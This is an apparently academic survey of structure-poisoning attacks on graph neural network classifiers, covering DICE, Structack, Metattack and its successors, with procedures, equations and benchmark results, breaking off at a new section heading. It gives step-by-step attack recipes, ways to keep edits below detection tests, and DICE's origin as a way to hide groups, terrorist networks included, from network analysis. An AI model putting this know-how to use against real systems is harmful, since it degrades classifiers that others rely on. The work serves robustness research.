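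The comparison does not hold the number of flips constant. The runs with mostly additions changed the number of edges in the graph by less than 5%, and the runs with mostly removals changed it by much more. This favours removal, but removal still did worse. However, the measure is the difference in edge counts before and after the attack, so adding 100 edges and removing 100 others counts as no change, and the true number of flips in the mixed runs could be much larger than 5% of the edges. The results were nearly tied in one case, when the important nodes were chosen with PGExplainer instead. GraphSAGE's error rate on Cora was then 24.9% with mostly additions and 25.2% with mostly removals.

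## DICE: random edits guided by class labels

DICE cuts edges within a class and adds edges between classes, the two edits that usually do harm on a homophilic graph. It picks the edges at random, without using a model. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues introduced the method in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, a 2016 preprint whose journal version appeared in 2018. They asked how a group of people could rearrange their own links so that network-analysis software would overlook the group. Their examples included activists avoiding a hostile government and terrorists avoiding the police.

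### Hiding a community

Community-detection algorithms divide a network into groups that have many links inside them and few between them. The name DICE stands for "disconnect internally, connect externally", and the method gives a community with a budget of $b$ edits two instructions:

1. Members cut $d$ of the links among themselves, where $d$ is at most $b$.
2. Members form $b-d$ new links with people outside the community.

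The members don't need to know the rest of the network or which algorithm the other side uses.

Waniek and colleagues tested DICE on three terrorist networks, on fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and on randomly generated networks. They ran one of seven detection algorithms, picked the median-sized community it found, and had the members apply DICE in rounds until they had made about one edit each. After each round they ran the algorithm again and scored how well the community was hidden. The score is the average of two quantities, one that rises as the algorithm spreads the members over more groups, and the share of outsiders placed in a group with at least one member. For example, if the algorithm sorts 12 people into three groups and splits a four-person community two, one and one, the two quantities are 0.5 and 1, and the score is 0.75. If the algorithm still finds the community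 as a group of its own, the score is 0.

DICE hid the groups with varying success and was least effective against the Infomap algorithm. The split between removals and additions made little difference. Waniek and colleagues welcomed this because members lose a real relationship when they remove a link, but need the other person's consent to add a fake one. In a citation network, by contrast, adding a link is easier than removing one.

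### Why both edits lower modularity

Waniek and colleagues based DICE on modularity, an index that Newman and Girvan proposed for judging how well a grouping fits a network. Many detection algorithms search for the grouping that maximises it. For a network with $m$ edges, it is

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{D_c}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

where $L_c$ is the number of edges inside group $c$ and $D_c$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The second is the share one would expect there if the edges were shuffled at random while every node kept its degree.

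Let $p$ be the share of edges inside groups. Removing one of these edges lowers $p$ by $(1-p)/(m-1)$, and adding an edge between groups lowers it by $p/(m+1)$. If the groups have similar total degrees, the second term of $Q$ barely changes, so both edits lower $Q$. When most edges are inside groups, adding an edge between groups lowers $Q$ more than removing one inside a group. For example, a network might have two groups, A and B, with 40 edges inside each and 20 between them.

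| Ten edits | Internal edges | All edges | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Remove ten edges inside A | 70 | 90 | 0.27 |
| Remove five inside A, add five between A and B | 75 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Add ten edges between A and B | 80 | 110 | 0.23 |

The same arithmetic explains why, on Cora, adding cross-class edges changes the same-class share about four times as much as removing same-class edges.

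Removal can also backfire by raising modularity. If group A has 60 internal edges and group B has 20, with 20 between them, deleting one edge inside A raises modularity slightly because the network's edges are concentrated in A. *Measuring Node Contribution to Community Structure with Modularity Vitality* (2020) similarly reports that removing accounts that bridge communities raised modularity, because it left the communities more separate.

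Waniek and colleagues found that the split between removing and adding edges made little difference, although modularity alone would suggest that a group should use its whole budget on additions. One likely reason is that the formula above scores a fixed grouping, whereas a detection algorithm searches for a new one after each round.

### From communities to node classifiers

In attacks on node classifiers, classes take the place of communities, and the attacker edits the whole graph instead of the links around one group. The version in DeepRobust, a code library from Jin and colleagues' team, works as follows:

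1. Take the graph, the budget, and the true label of every node, including the test nodes.
2. For each flip, choose at random whether to remove or to add an edge.
3. To remove, pick a random edge whose two ends have the same label and delete it.
4. To add, pick a random unconnected pair of nodes with different labels and connect them.
5. Repeat until the budget is spent, without using the same pair twice. The victim then trains on the altered graph.

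The random choice in step 2 splits the budget almost evenly. Jin and colleagues counted the edits on the 5,069-edge version of Cora. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts and the share of original edges that join nodes of the same class, which is 80.4%.

| Budget | Edges added | Edges removed | Clustering coefficient | Cross-class share of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.238 | 19.6% |
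| 5% | 125 | 128 | 0.217 | 22.1% |
| 15% | 377 | 383 | 0.177 | 27.1% |
| 25% | 625 | 642 | 0.144 | 32.1% |

DICE hardly changes the number of edges, so counting edges would not reveal the attack. But the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are linked, falls steadily. Deleting same-class edges breaks up triangles, and random edges between classes seldom form new ones.

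Based on the table, DICE is probably weak because it spreads new edges across the graph instead of concentrating them on papers with few links, where each would do the most damage. At a 5% budget, the 125 new edges have 250 ends to distribute over 2,485 papers, or about one misleading link for every ten papers.

### Different methods under one name

Published DICE results do not all come from the same procedure. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023) took its DICE baseline from DeepRobust's code, so its results use the even random split. GreatX, another library of graph attacks, picks a random node and then one of its neighbours. It removes the edge between them only if their labels match and neither node would be left without edges. DeepRobust's documentation describes a rule against isolating nodes for Metattack but not for DICE.

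Picking a node first also makes the attack more likely to pick edges between low-degree nodes. The chance of drawing an edge is proportional to $1/d_u + 1/d_v$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of its ends. An edge between two papers with two links each is ten times as likely to be drawn as one between two papers with 20 links each. Low-degree nodes are easier to attack, so this version should do somewhat more damage per removal than one that draws evenly from all same-class edges.

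Another variant of DICE needs only the training labels, like the attacks it competes with. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) labelled each unlabelled node with the class a model predicted most confidently. Some of the edits will be misguided where those predictions are wrong.

The version that differs most from the original DICE attacks chosen nodes. In *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks* (Regol, Pal and Coates, 2020), the attacker removes a fraction $\beta$ of each target's edges at random, $\lceil \beta d_v \rceil$ for a target with degree $d_v$, and links the target to the same number of nodes from other classes. The target's degree stays the same, so the attack can't be detected from it. Because the removals ignore labels, they mostly cut edges within a class only if most of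 the target's neighbours share its class.

They poisoned 50 test nodes at a time and trained a GCN with ten labelled papers per class. On Cora, the GCN classified 51.2% of the targets correctly when the attacker replaced half of their links ($\beta = 0.5$) and 38.8% when it replaced three quarters ($\beta = 0.75$). A neural network that ignored the edges reached 48.9%, so using the edges lowered accuracy at the higher rate. A target with four links takes four flips at $\beta = 0.5$ and six at $\beta = 0.75$. The attack is therefore far more concentrated than the untargeted one, and their results are not comparable.

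### What a removal-only rule leaves

If DICE may only remove edges, steps 2 and 4 no longer apply, and the attacker deletes random same-class edges until the budget runs out. This is Waniek and colleagues' heuristic with $d = b$. Chen and colleagues use this version in their removal-only comparison, so DICE cannot add edges there, which is the more damaging edit.

What remains is close to random deletion. On Cora, an attacker who ignored the labels would still delete a same-class edge four times out of five. The labels only prevent the attacker from deleting a cross-class edge, which would often help the model. Random deletion can even help too. Jin and colleagues describe a defence that drops random edges during training and improves accuracy by about 1%. That defence drops different edges as training goes on, whereas a poisoning attacker deletes edges permanently. Still, a GCN that can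 tolerate losing random edges during training is unlikely to suffer much from losing 5% of its same-class edges.

Class labels should also help DICE less in adding edges when a graph has many classes. In a graph with seven equally large classes, about six out of seven random pairs of nodes would be in different classes anyway, compared with about half in a graph with two. Cora has seven classes, but they differ in size, so this figure is only a rough guide there.

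### Cost, and what it means to beat DICE

DICE takes little computation because it never trains a model or computes a gradient. For each flip, it draws a pair of nodes and compares their labels, and on Cora most draws succeed. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) reports running times for several attacks at a 5% budget. On Cora, DICE took about four seconds, Metattack almost eight minutes and PGD, another gradient method, 12 minutes. On Pubmed, DICE took about three minutes and PGD 26 hours. Metattack did not fit in the graphics card's 16 GB of memory there and had not finished after three weeks on CPUs.

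This makes DICE a natural minimum standard for other attacks, since one that spends hours computing gradients should do more damage than random edits guided by class labels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRobust*, describe DICE as a widely used baseline for untargeted attacks. Some researchers expect little of it. Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020), in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, gave DICE budgets of 10% to 100% of the edges, but Metattack and PGD only 1% to 10%.

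Beating DICE is only limited evidence that an attack searches well. DICE has to use about half its budget on removing edges, while most attacks can use nearly all of theirs on adding them, so a method could beat DICE by adding more edges without choosing them any better. Random cross-class additions alone would be a stricter test. On the other hand, DICE has access to the test labels, which makes it a stronger baseline than an attacker with the same information as Metattack could build. Some attacks still fail to beat it. In Hussain and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, min-max, PGD's poisoning counterpart, took over 13 minutes and did less damage than DICE did in eight seconds.

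### Structack: choosing edges without labels

Hussain and colleagues' own attack, Structack, is also a heuristic that uses no model, but it needs even less information than DICE because it uses only the edges, not the labels or features. It exploits the fact that neighbours with few links have more influence in a GCN. It also uses distance in place of the missing labels, since nodes that are far apart in a homophilic graph are likely to belong to different classes.

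Before building the attack, they tested how node degree and distance affect the damage done by added edges. They sorted nodes into ten groups by degree, added 5% more edges between random pairs from chosen groups, and retrained a GCN. Links between low-degree nodes did the most damage. In a similar test with ten groups based on distance, links between distant nodes did more damage than links between close ones.

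With a budget of $k$ additions, Structack then works in three steps:

1. Rank the nodes by centrality, a measure of how well connected they are, and take the $2k$ lowest. The simplest measure is degree.
2. Split them into two halves and compute how similar each node in one half is to each node in the other, for example by the density of links between their communities.
3. Pair the nodes so that the total similarity is as small as possible, and add an edge between the two nodes of each pair.

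On Cora, a 5% budget adds 253 edges, which join 506 low-degree papers in pairs. The pairing takes on the order of $k^3$ operations, but with degree as the centrality measure and communities as the similarity measure, the whole attack took about three seconds on Cora and under two minutes on Pubmed. The table compares a GCN's accuracy after this version of the attack with its accuracy after random additions with the same budget.

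| Graph | Clean | Random additions | Structack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.9% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Cora | 83.4% | 80.6% | 78.5% |
| Cora-ML | 85.1% | 82.2% | 80.1% |
| Polblogs | 94.7% | 83.6% | 75.7% |

Both attacks only add edges, so the gap between the last two columns measures how much Structack gains by choosing where to add them. The gap is about two points on Cora and Cora-ML and eight on Polblogs. On Citeseer, neither attack lowered accuracy. Structack did more damage than DICE on Cora, where DICE left accuracy at 80.1%, but less on Citeseer and Pubmed. Hussain and colleagues tried 24 combinations of centrality and similarity measures. The best seven did not differ significantly, and the choice of nodes mattered more than how the attack paired them.

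Structack is easier to detect than DICE because it adds links to the least connected nodes. Hussain and colleagues compared degrees and clustering coefficients before and after each attack, and called an attack unnoticeable if a statistical test found no significant change in either. On Cora, DICE went unnoticed with budgets of up to 5%, random additions with up to 2.5%, and the degree-based version of Structack with up to 0.75%, or about 38 edges. The accuracies in the table therefore come from a budget more than six times the largest at which Structack would go unnoticed on Cora. Part of DICE's advantage comes from its removals, which offset its additions and keep the total number of links almost constant.

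## Metattack: greedy edits chosen by gradients through training

Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, trains a surrogate model on the graph and estimates how each possible edge addition or removal would change the model's errors after training. It makes the change with the largest estimated effect, retrains the surrogate and repeats. DICE and Structack pick edges by fixed rules, without a model. Metattack takes far more computation than DICE, but on most graphs it does far more damage.

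### Treating the graph as a setting of the training procedure

Metattack addresses the bilevel poisoning problem, in which the trained weights depend on the altered graph. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{eval}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ be the loss the attacker wants to raise, and let $W$ be the surrogate model's weights.

Zügner and Günnemann borrow a technique from meta-learning, where researchers improve a setting of the training procedure, such as the learning rate, by computing how a small change in it would affect the trained model's error. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as such a setting and changes it to increase the error.

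The surrogate is Nettack's linear two-layer model with the softmax kept, $\mathrm{softmax}(S^2XW)$. Its weights start at random values $W_0$ and take $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \alpha\,\nabla_{W_t}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(W_t, A).$$

Every step depends on the graph, so the final weights $W_T$ do too. Writing out all the steps in this way, which is known as unrolling, turns $W_T$ into a function of $A$ that a program can differentiate. The derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the graph is the meta-gradient:

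$$\nabla_A^{\mathrm{meta}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{eval}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{eval}}}{\partial W_T}\,\nabla_A W_T, \qquad \nabla_A W_{t+1} = \nabla_A W_t - \alpha\,\nabla_A\nabla_{W_t}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(W_t, A).$$

The direct term, $\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{eval}}/\partial A$, measures how an edge affects the loss through the model's predictions, with the trained weights held fixed. The training term, which contains $\nabla_A W_T$, measures how the edge affects the loss by changing those weights. Computing it requires taking the gradient of a gradient at every training step.

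A toy model shows why the training term matters. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, which starts at 0 and takes one training step with learning rate 0.5. A training node receives its only feature, the number 1, over an edge with entry $a$, so the model predicts $aw$ for it. A test node has the feature 1 itself, so the model predicts $w$. Both predictions should be 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

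Training moves $w$ to $0.5a$, which makes the test loss $\tfrac12(0.5a-1)^2$, or 0.125 when the edge exists. The direct term is zero because the edge affects the test node's prediction only through $w$. The meta-gradient is $0.5\,(0.5a-1) = -0.25$, so the edge lowers the test loss. If the attacker removes it, $w$ stays at 0 and the test loss rises to 0.5.

### From gradients to flips

A gradient describes small changes, but an attacker can only add or remove whole edges. Zügner and Günnemann compute the gradient as if the entries of $A$ could take any value, and then use it to rank complete flips. The score of a node pair is

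$$S(u,v) = \nabla^{\mathrm{meta}}_{a_{uv}} \cdot (1 - 2a_{uv}),$$

where $a_{uv}$ is the pair's current entry in the adjacency matrix. The factor is $+1$ for a missing edge, which an attacker can only add, and $-1$ for an existing edge, which an attacker can only remove. A high score means that the flip should raise the loss. In the toy model, the edge scores $-0.25 \times (1-2) = +0.25$. The score correctly marks the removal as harmful, but it understates the actual increase of 0.375, because the loss does not change at a constant rate as $a$ goes from 1 to 0.

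The main version of Metattack works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph with the known labels, and record its predicted class for every unlabelled node.
2. Give the surrogate new random weights and train it on the current graph for $T$ steps, which is 100 in most of the experiments.
3. Compute the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the recorded predictions as labels, and work backwards through all the training steps to get the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
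4. Turn the gradients into scores, rule out flips that would isolate a node or change the degree distribution too much, and make the flip with the highest remaining score.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Metattack searches greedily, like Nettack, but it trains a new surrogate after every flip and accounts for how each flip will affect training.

### Which labels and which gradients

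Zügner and Günnemann try both of the usual substitutes for the hidden test labels. Meta-Train raises the loss on the training nodes, whose labels the attacker has, because a model that can't fit its training data is unlikely to do well on other nodes. However, an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still make many test errors. Meta-Self, the version described in the steps above, raises the loss on the unlabelled nodes using predicted labels. Both versions train the surrogate only on the true training labels.

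They also test cheaper gradients. The first-order approximation trains the surrogate, treats the final weights as constants and keeps only the direct term. In the toy model it would give the edge a score of zero. The other approximations add up direct gradients from every training step:

$$\nabla_A^{\mathrm{meta}} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\lambda\,\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\tilde{W}_t, A) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}(\tilde{W}_t, A)\Big].$$

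Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}$ is the loss on the unlabelled nodes with predicted labels, and the tilde means that the program treats the weights at each step as constants. This avoids second-order derivatives and lets the program discard each step's weights after using them.

| Variant | Nodes in the attacker's loss | Labels for these nodes | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Train | Training nodes | True | Full meta-gradient |
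| Meta-Self | Unlabelled nodes | Predicted | Full meta-gradient |
| A-Meta-Train ($\lambda = 1$) | Training nodes | True | Sum over training steps |
| A-Meta-Self ($\lambda = 0$) | Unlabelled nodes | Predicted | Sum over training steps |
| A-Meta-Both ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Both | True and predicted | Sum over training steps |

### The original results

Zügner and Günnemann attacked Cora-ML, Citeseer and Polblogs with 10% of the nodes labelled. They used five random splits and trained each victim model ten times per attack. The table gives the GCN's accuracy after each method changed 5% of the edges (399 flips on Cora-ML, 187 on Citeseer and 835 on Polblogs). The last row is a version of Metattack with access to the true test labels, which a real attacker would not have.

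| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 71.5% | 93.6% |
| First-order | 82.8% | 71.7% | 92.2% |
| DICE | 82.0% | 71.1% | 88.8% |
| A-Meta-Both | 79.3% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| A-Meta-Train | 78.2% | 68.1% | 88.1% |
| Meta-Train | 78.0% | 69.7% | 83.7% |
| Meta-Self | 75.5% | 65.4% | 77.5% |
| Meta-Self with true test labels | 79.0% | 65.8% | 74.4% |

On Cora-ML, Meta-Self lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.9 points, while DICE lowered it by 1.4 despite knowing the test labels. The first-order attack did less damage than DICE on all three graphs, so a gradient that ignores training is a poor way to choose poisoning edits. Giving Metattack the true test labels helped it on Polblogs but not on the other two graphs, which suggests that errors in the predicted labels did not limit the attack on those two.

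The damage depends heavily on the budget. With a budget of 1% of the edges, Meta-Self lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by only 0.4 points, to 83.0%. At 10%, Meta-Self lowered it to 65.5% and Meta-Train to 62.7%, compared with 80.5% for DICE.

Zügner and Günnemann found that, on Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges with Meta-Self made two graph models less accurate than a logistic regression that ignores the citations and uses only the papers' words. On the clean graph, both models, a GCN and Column Networks, beat the regression. After the attack, their accuracies fell to 65.4% and 67.8%, respectively.

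The attack also lowers the accuracy of some models that work quite differently from the surrogate. DeepWalk builds node embeddings from random walks along the edges and uses no features. A classifier trained on its embeddings reached 94.7% accuracy on the clean Polblogs graph and 41.0% after Meta-Self, which is worse than guessing because Polblogs has only two classes. But on Citeseer, Meta-Self left DeepWalk's accuracy unchanged at about 65%, while DICE lowered it to 60.9%.

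An attacker who knows only part of the graph does much less damage. In one test, the attacker saw the labelled nodes and enough surrounding nodes to make up 30% of the graph. Using only this part, the attacker changed 10% of the edges and raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when Meta-Self had the whole graph. On Citeseer the error rate hardly changed, from 28.5% to 28.7%.

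Letting Metattack change words in the Citeseer papers as well as edges did not make it stronger. With the same total number of changes, the GCN's error rate was 37.2%, against 38.6% for edge flips alone. Zügner and Günnemann attribute this to counting both kinds of change equally toward the limit, since changing a word probably does less harm than changing an edge. But a search that always picked the most damaging change would have avoided the word changes, so the result also shows that the gradient sometimes ranks changes wrongly.

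### What it adds and what it removes

Zügner and Günnemann sorted Meta-Self's flips on Cora-ML by type:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |

About 81% of the flips are additions. This fits the single-edge experiments, in which additions were more damaging, but the attack still removes edges far more often than random flips would. Existing edges make up 0.2% of the node pairs in Cora-ML but account for 19% of the flips.

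The classes of the nodes explain little of this pattern. About 88% of the additions join different classes and about 80% of the removals cut an edge within a class, but random flips would give similar shares on a graph like Cora. DICE always adds edges between classes and removes edges within them, yet it does much less harm, so the difference must come from which nodes Metattack picks. Zügner and Günnemann found only a slight preference for adding edges between nodes that had few links and were far apart. They did not explain what makes the chosen edges so destructive.

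### Turning Metattack into a removal-only attack

Metattack chooses its flip from a list of scores, so an attacker can forbid additions by striking every missing edge off that list:

$$S_{\mathrm{remove}}(u,v) = \begin{cases} -\nabla^{\mathrm{meta}}_{a_{uv}} & \text{if } a_{uv} = 1,\\[2pt] -\infty & \text{if } a_{uv} = 0.\end{cases}$$

The rest of the loop stays the same. Each round removes the edge with the most negative gradient, meaning the one that seems to help the model most, and then retrains the surrogate. Because a removed edge has an entry of 0, the attack can't restore it.

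Setting the scores of missing edges to zero instead of minus infinity would be a subtle mistake. If every remaining removal appeared to help the model, all the existing edges would have negative scores, and the program would pick a missing edge.

This mask restricts Metattack to removals, which made up only about a fifth of its edits on Cora-ML when it could also add edges. With the same budget, a removal-only version must make about five times as many removals, most of which would have ranked below an addition in the unrestricted attack. Its removals may still be better than DICE's, because it can estimate which same-class edges matter most to training.

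### What each flip costs

On the full Cora graph, a 5% budget allows 271 flips, and Metattack trains the surrogate from scratch for each one. At 100 steps per training run, that is 27,100 training steps, and the attack has to backpropagate through all of them. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, timed Meta-Self at 210 seconds for this task on a V100 graphics card, or just under 0.8 seconds per flip, and DICE at three seconds in total.

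Memory is the tighter limit. The meta-gradient has one entry for every pair of nodes, and a program that stores it as a full matrix of 32-bit numbers needs four bytes per entry:

| Graph | Entries in the matrix | Memory for one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | $2{,}708^2 \approx 7.3$ million | 29 MB |
| Pubmed | $19{,}717^2 \approx 389$ million | 1.6 GB |

Zügner and Günnemann give the time for one meta-gradient as $O(T \cdot N^2)$ and the memory as $O(N^2 + T \cdot |\theta|)$, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. The $T \cdot |\theta|$ term is for storing the weights after each training step. It is small on Cora, where the linear surrogate has $1{,}433 \times 7 = 10{,}031$ weights and 100 copies take about 4 MB.

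Measured memory use is much higher than this formula suggests. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) reports 5.5 GB for Metattack on the 2,485-node version of Cora, where one full matrix takes about 25 MB. That is roughly 220 matrices, or about two per training step, probably because standard gradient software keeps the intermediate results of every step until it has worked backwards through them. At the same rate, Pubmed would need about 350 GB, so the full version of Metattack runs out of memory there.

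The summed approximations avoid storing the training run, so they need only $O(N^2)$ memory. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that this lets an ordinary graphics card handle graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes. They attacked Pubmed using A-Meta-Self with 30 training steps and a 5% budget. The attack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 86.2% to 83.6%, slightly more than DICE, which lowered it to 84.7%.

Shorter training also saves time and memory, but its effect on the damage is unpredictable. With 10 training steps instead of 100, Meta-Self did more damage on Cora-ML, leaving the GCN at 70.3%, but much less on Citeseer, leaving it at 70.1%.

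A removal-only attack could use far less memory and computation. On Cora, it needs gradients for only the 5,429 existing edges instead of all 7.3 million matrix entries, which cuts the gradient itself from 29 MB to 22 KB. Zügner and Günnemann point out that filtering the candidates in advance would drastically reduce the resources needed, though they didn't try it. The program has to store the graph as a list of edges, because computing the full matrix and then applying the mask saves nothing. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* proposes a method that reduces the other main source of computation by not retraining the surrogate for every flip.

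### Wasting flips on nodes that are already wrong

Several later attacks keep Metattack's loop and change one of its losses. GraD, from Liu and colleagues, changes the loss that the attacker tries to increase. The same mask would make each of these attacks removal-only.

Meta-Self uses the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ for a node to which the surrogate gives probability $p$ of belonging to its recorded class. The derivative of this loss with respect to $p$ has size $1/p$, so nodes with lower probabilities influence the gradient more. Liu and colleagues show why this is a problem with a two-class example. Removing an edge lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.2 at one end and from 0.7 to 0.6 at the other. The node at 0.2 is now misclassified, so the next flip should target the node at 0.6. But the derivatives have sizes $1/0.2 = 5$ and $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$, so the attack is likely to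 keep targeting the node that is already misclassified.

GraD replaces the logarithm with the probability itself, so the attacker tries to lower the sum of $p$ over the unlabelled nodes, and the factor $1/p$ disappears from the gradient. Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities after each attack. Meta-Self left many nodes with very high or very low values. GraD left fewer at both extremes, which means it spread its budget over more nodes. The table gives a GCN's accuracy after a 5% attack.

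| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 84.0% | 69.9% | 95.4% |
| DICE | 80.9% | 82.5% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Meta-Self | 75.8% | 76.2% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| GraD | 71.4% | 75.0% | 55.8% | 69.5% |

GraD beats Meta-Self by 1.2 to 6.3 points and runs slightly faster, taking 200 seconds on Cora. The improvement is less reliable when the victim isn't a GCN. Against GraphSAGE on Polblogs, Meta-Self did more damage than GraD, and against GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, GraD's lead on Citeseer was only 0.2 points.

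### Staying close to the labelled nodes

Yoon and colleagues found a different kind of waste. They ran several attacks on Citeseer with a 5% budget and 10% of the nodes labelled, and counted how many flips involved labelled nodes, averaged over several runs.

| Attack | Both nodes labelled | One labelled | Neither labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| GraD | 6.0 | 175.0 | 0.5 |
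| PGD | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |

In about 81% of node pairs, neither node has a label, but Metattack made almost none of its flips there. This partly answers the question Zügner and Günnemann left open about which nodes the attack picks.

The training term of the meta-gradient causes this. The surrogate's training loss covers only labelled nodes, so an edge can affect training only if it lies close to one of them. Yoon and colleagues measured both terms separately. The direct term was about equally large for all three kinds of pair, but the training term was much larger for pairs with a labelled node. More flips went to pairs without a labelled node when they fixed the surrogate's weights, which removes the training term, and also when they labelled more nodes.

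However, fixing the weights also made the attack much weaker, just as the first-order approximation did little damage in the original experiments. Attacking near the labelled nodes is therefore a large part of why Metattack works, and a good repair has to widen the search without dropping the training term.

Their method, Metacon, does this by giving the unlabelled nodes a role in the surrogate's training. It makes a second copy of the graph with some edges missing and adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the surrogate for giving a node similar predictions in both copies and for keeping different nodes apart. The training loss becomes

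$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled nodes. This $\lambda$ sets the weight of the contrastive loss and has nothing to do with the one in Metattack's approximations. Yoon and colleagues prove that, for a linear surrogate and balanced classes, the contrastive loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy, so lowering it should push the surrogate towards the right classes. The choice of extra loss matters. When they added one that trains the surrogate to reconstruct the edges, the attack on Citeseer became weaker and the victim's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2%.

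Metacon has two versions. Metacon-S compares every unlabelled node with all other nodes and needs 22.4 GB of memory on Cora, four times as much as Metattack. Metacon-D compares the columns of the prediction table, one per class, and needs 6.3 GB. With 5% of the edges changed, Metacon-D improved modestly on Metattack, lowering a GCN's accuracy to 75.3% rather than 76.9% on Cora and to 63.9% rather than 65.9% on Citeseer. On Cora-ML the difference was 0.7 points, smaller than the variation between runs.

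### Labels that go out of date

Meta-Self records the surrogate's predictions once, on the clean graph, and uses them as labels throughout the attack. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) argue that these labels don't show how confident the surrogate was and become less relevant as the graph changes.

The MetaDist attack uses two surrogates, a student and a teacher. The student trains on the altered graph in every round, as in Metattack. The teacher, initially trained on the clean graph, supplies a probability for every class instead of a single label. The attacker looks for flips that drive the student's predictions away from the teacher's. After each round, the teacher also takes one small step in the direction of the student's last training gradient. Training the teacher fully on the altered graph would make it identical to the student and leave no difference to increase. But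 a teacher that never adapted would make unreliable predictions on a heavily altered graph.

The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c q_c \log(q_c/p_c)$, measures the two models' disagreement, where $q_c$ is the student's probability for class $c$ and $p_c$ is now the teacher's. Peng and Xu compare losses by the size of each node's contribution to the gradient, measured on the raw scores that go into the softmax. If $q$ is the student's probability for the class that the teacher favours, this contribution is $2(1-q)$ for cross-entropy and $2q(1-q)$ for GraD. With two classes, their formula for MetaDist simplifies to GraD's contribution multiplied by the gap between the two models' log-odds. The table gives the values for a teacher that is 99% sure.

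| Student's probability | Cross-entropy | GraD | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (still right) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.05 (already wrong) | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Cross-entropy has its largest gradients on nodes that are already misclassified, while the other two losses have theirs on undecided nodes. Peng and Xu also count MetaDist's larger values as an advantage because they give a clearer signal. That argument is doubtful, since the attack picks the flip with the highest score, and multiplying every score by the same number would not change the choice. The relative differences between nodes matter instead. MetaDist keeps some weight on nodes that are only just misclassified, and it made the victim model much more confident in its errors than GraD did.

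Their tests of the separate parts show that the loss matters more than the updated teacher. The table gives a GCN's accuracy after a 5% attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Version of MetaDist | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.23% | 57.55% | 68.06% | 73.77% |
| Teacher never updated | 68.37% | 61.48% | 72.42% | 76.32% |
| Ordinary instead of reverse divergence | 74.95% | 67.35% | 74.99% | 78.58% |

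Out-of-date labels therefore cost the attacker between one and four points, and an unsuitable loss costs between five and ten.

### How far the repairs can be trusted

Three teams ran overlapping sets of these attacks on Cora with a 5% budget and 10% of the nodes labelled. The table compares the GCN accuracies they report.

| Attack | Liu and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues | Peng and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
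| None | 81.7% | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| DICE | 80.9% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Meta-Self | 75.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |
| GraD | 71.4% | 76.8% | 69.5% |
| Metacon-D | – | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| MetaDist | – | – | 67.2% |

The results for DICE and Meta-Self agree to within two points, even though Liu and colleagues used the full graph and Yoon and colleagues used only its largest connected component. The results for the repairs do not agree. GraD is more than four points stronger than Meta-Self in two columns and no better in the third, where its accuracy varied by 2.4 points between runs. Metacon-D is stronger than Meta-Self in its own authors' experiments but weaker in Peng and Xu's, though Peng and Xu find it three points stronger on Citeseer.

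Each team's attack does best in its own column, which may be partly due to tuning. Yoon and colleagues searched for good settings for Metacon but ran the other attacks with the settings from their original papers. The evidence that cross-entropy wastes part of the budget is fairly strong, because two teams found large gains from replacing it and the explanation is simple. The evidence that widening the search beyond the labelled nodes helps is weaker.

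## GraphPoison: an attack on node embeddings

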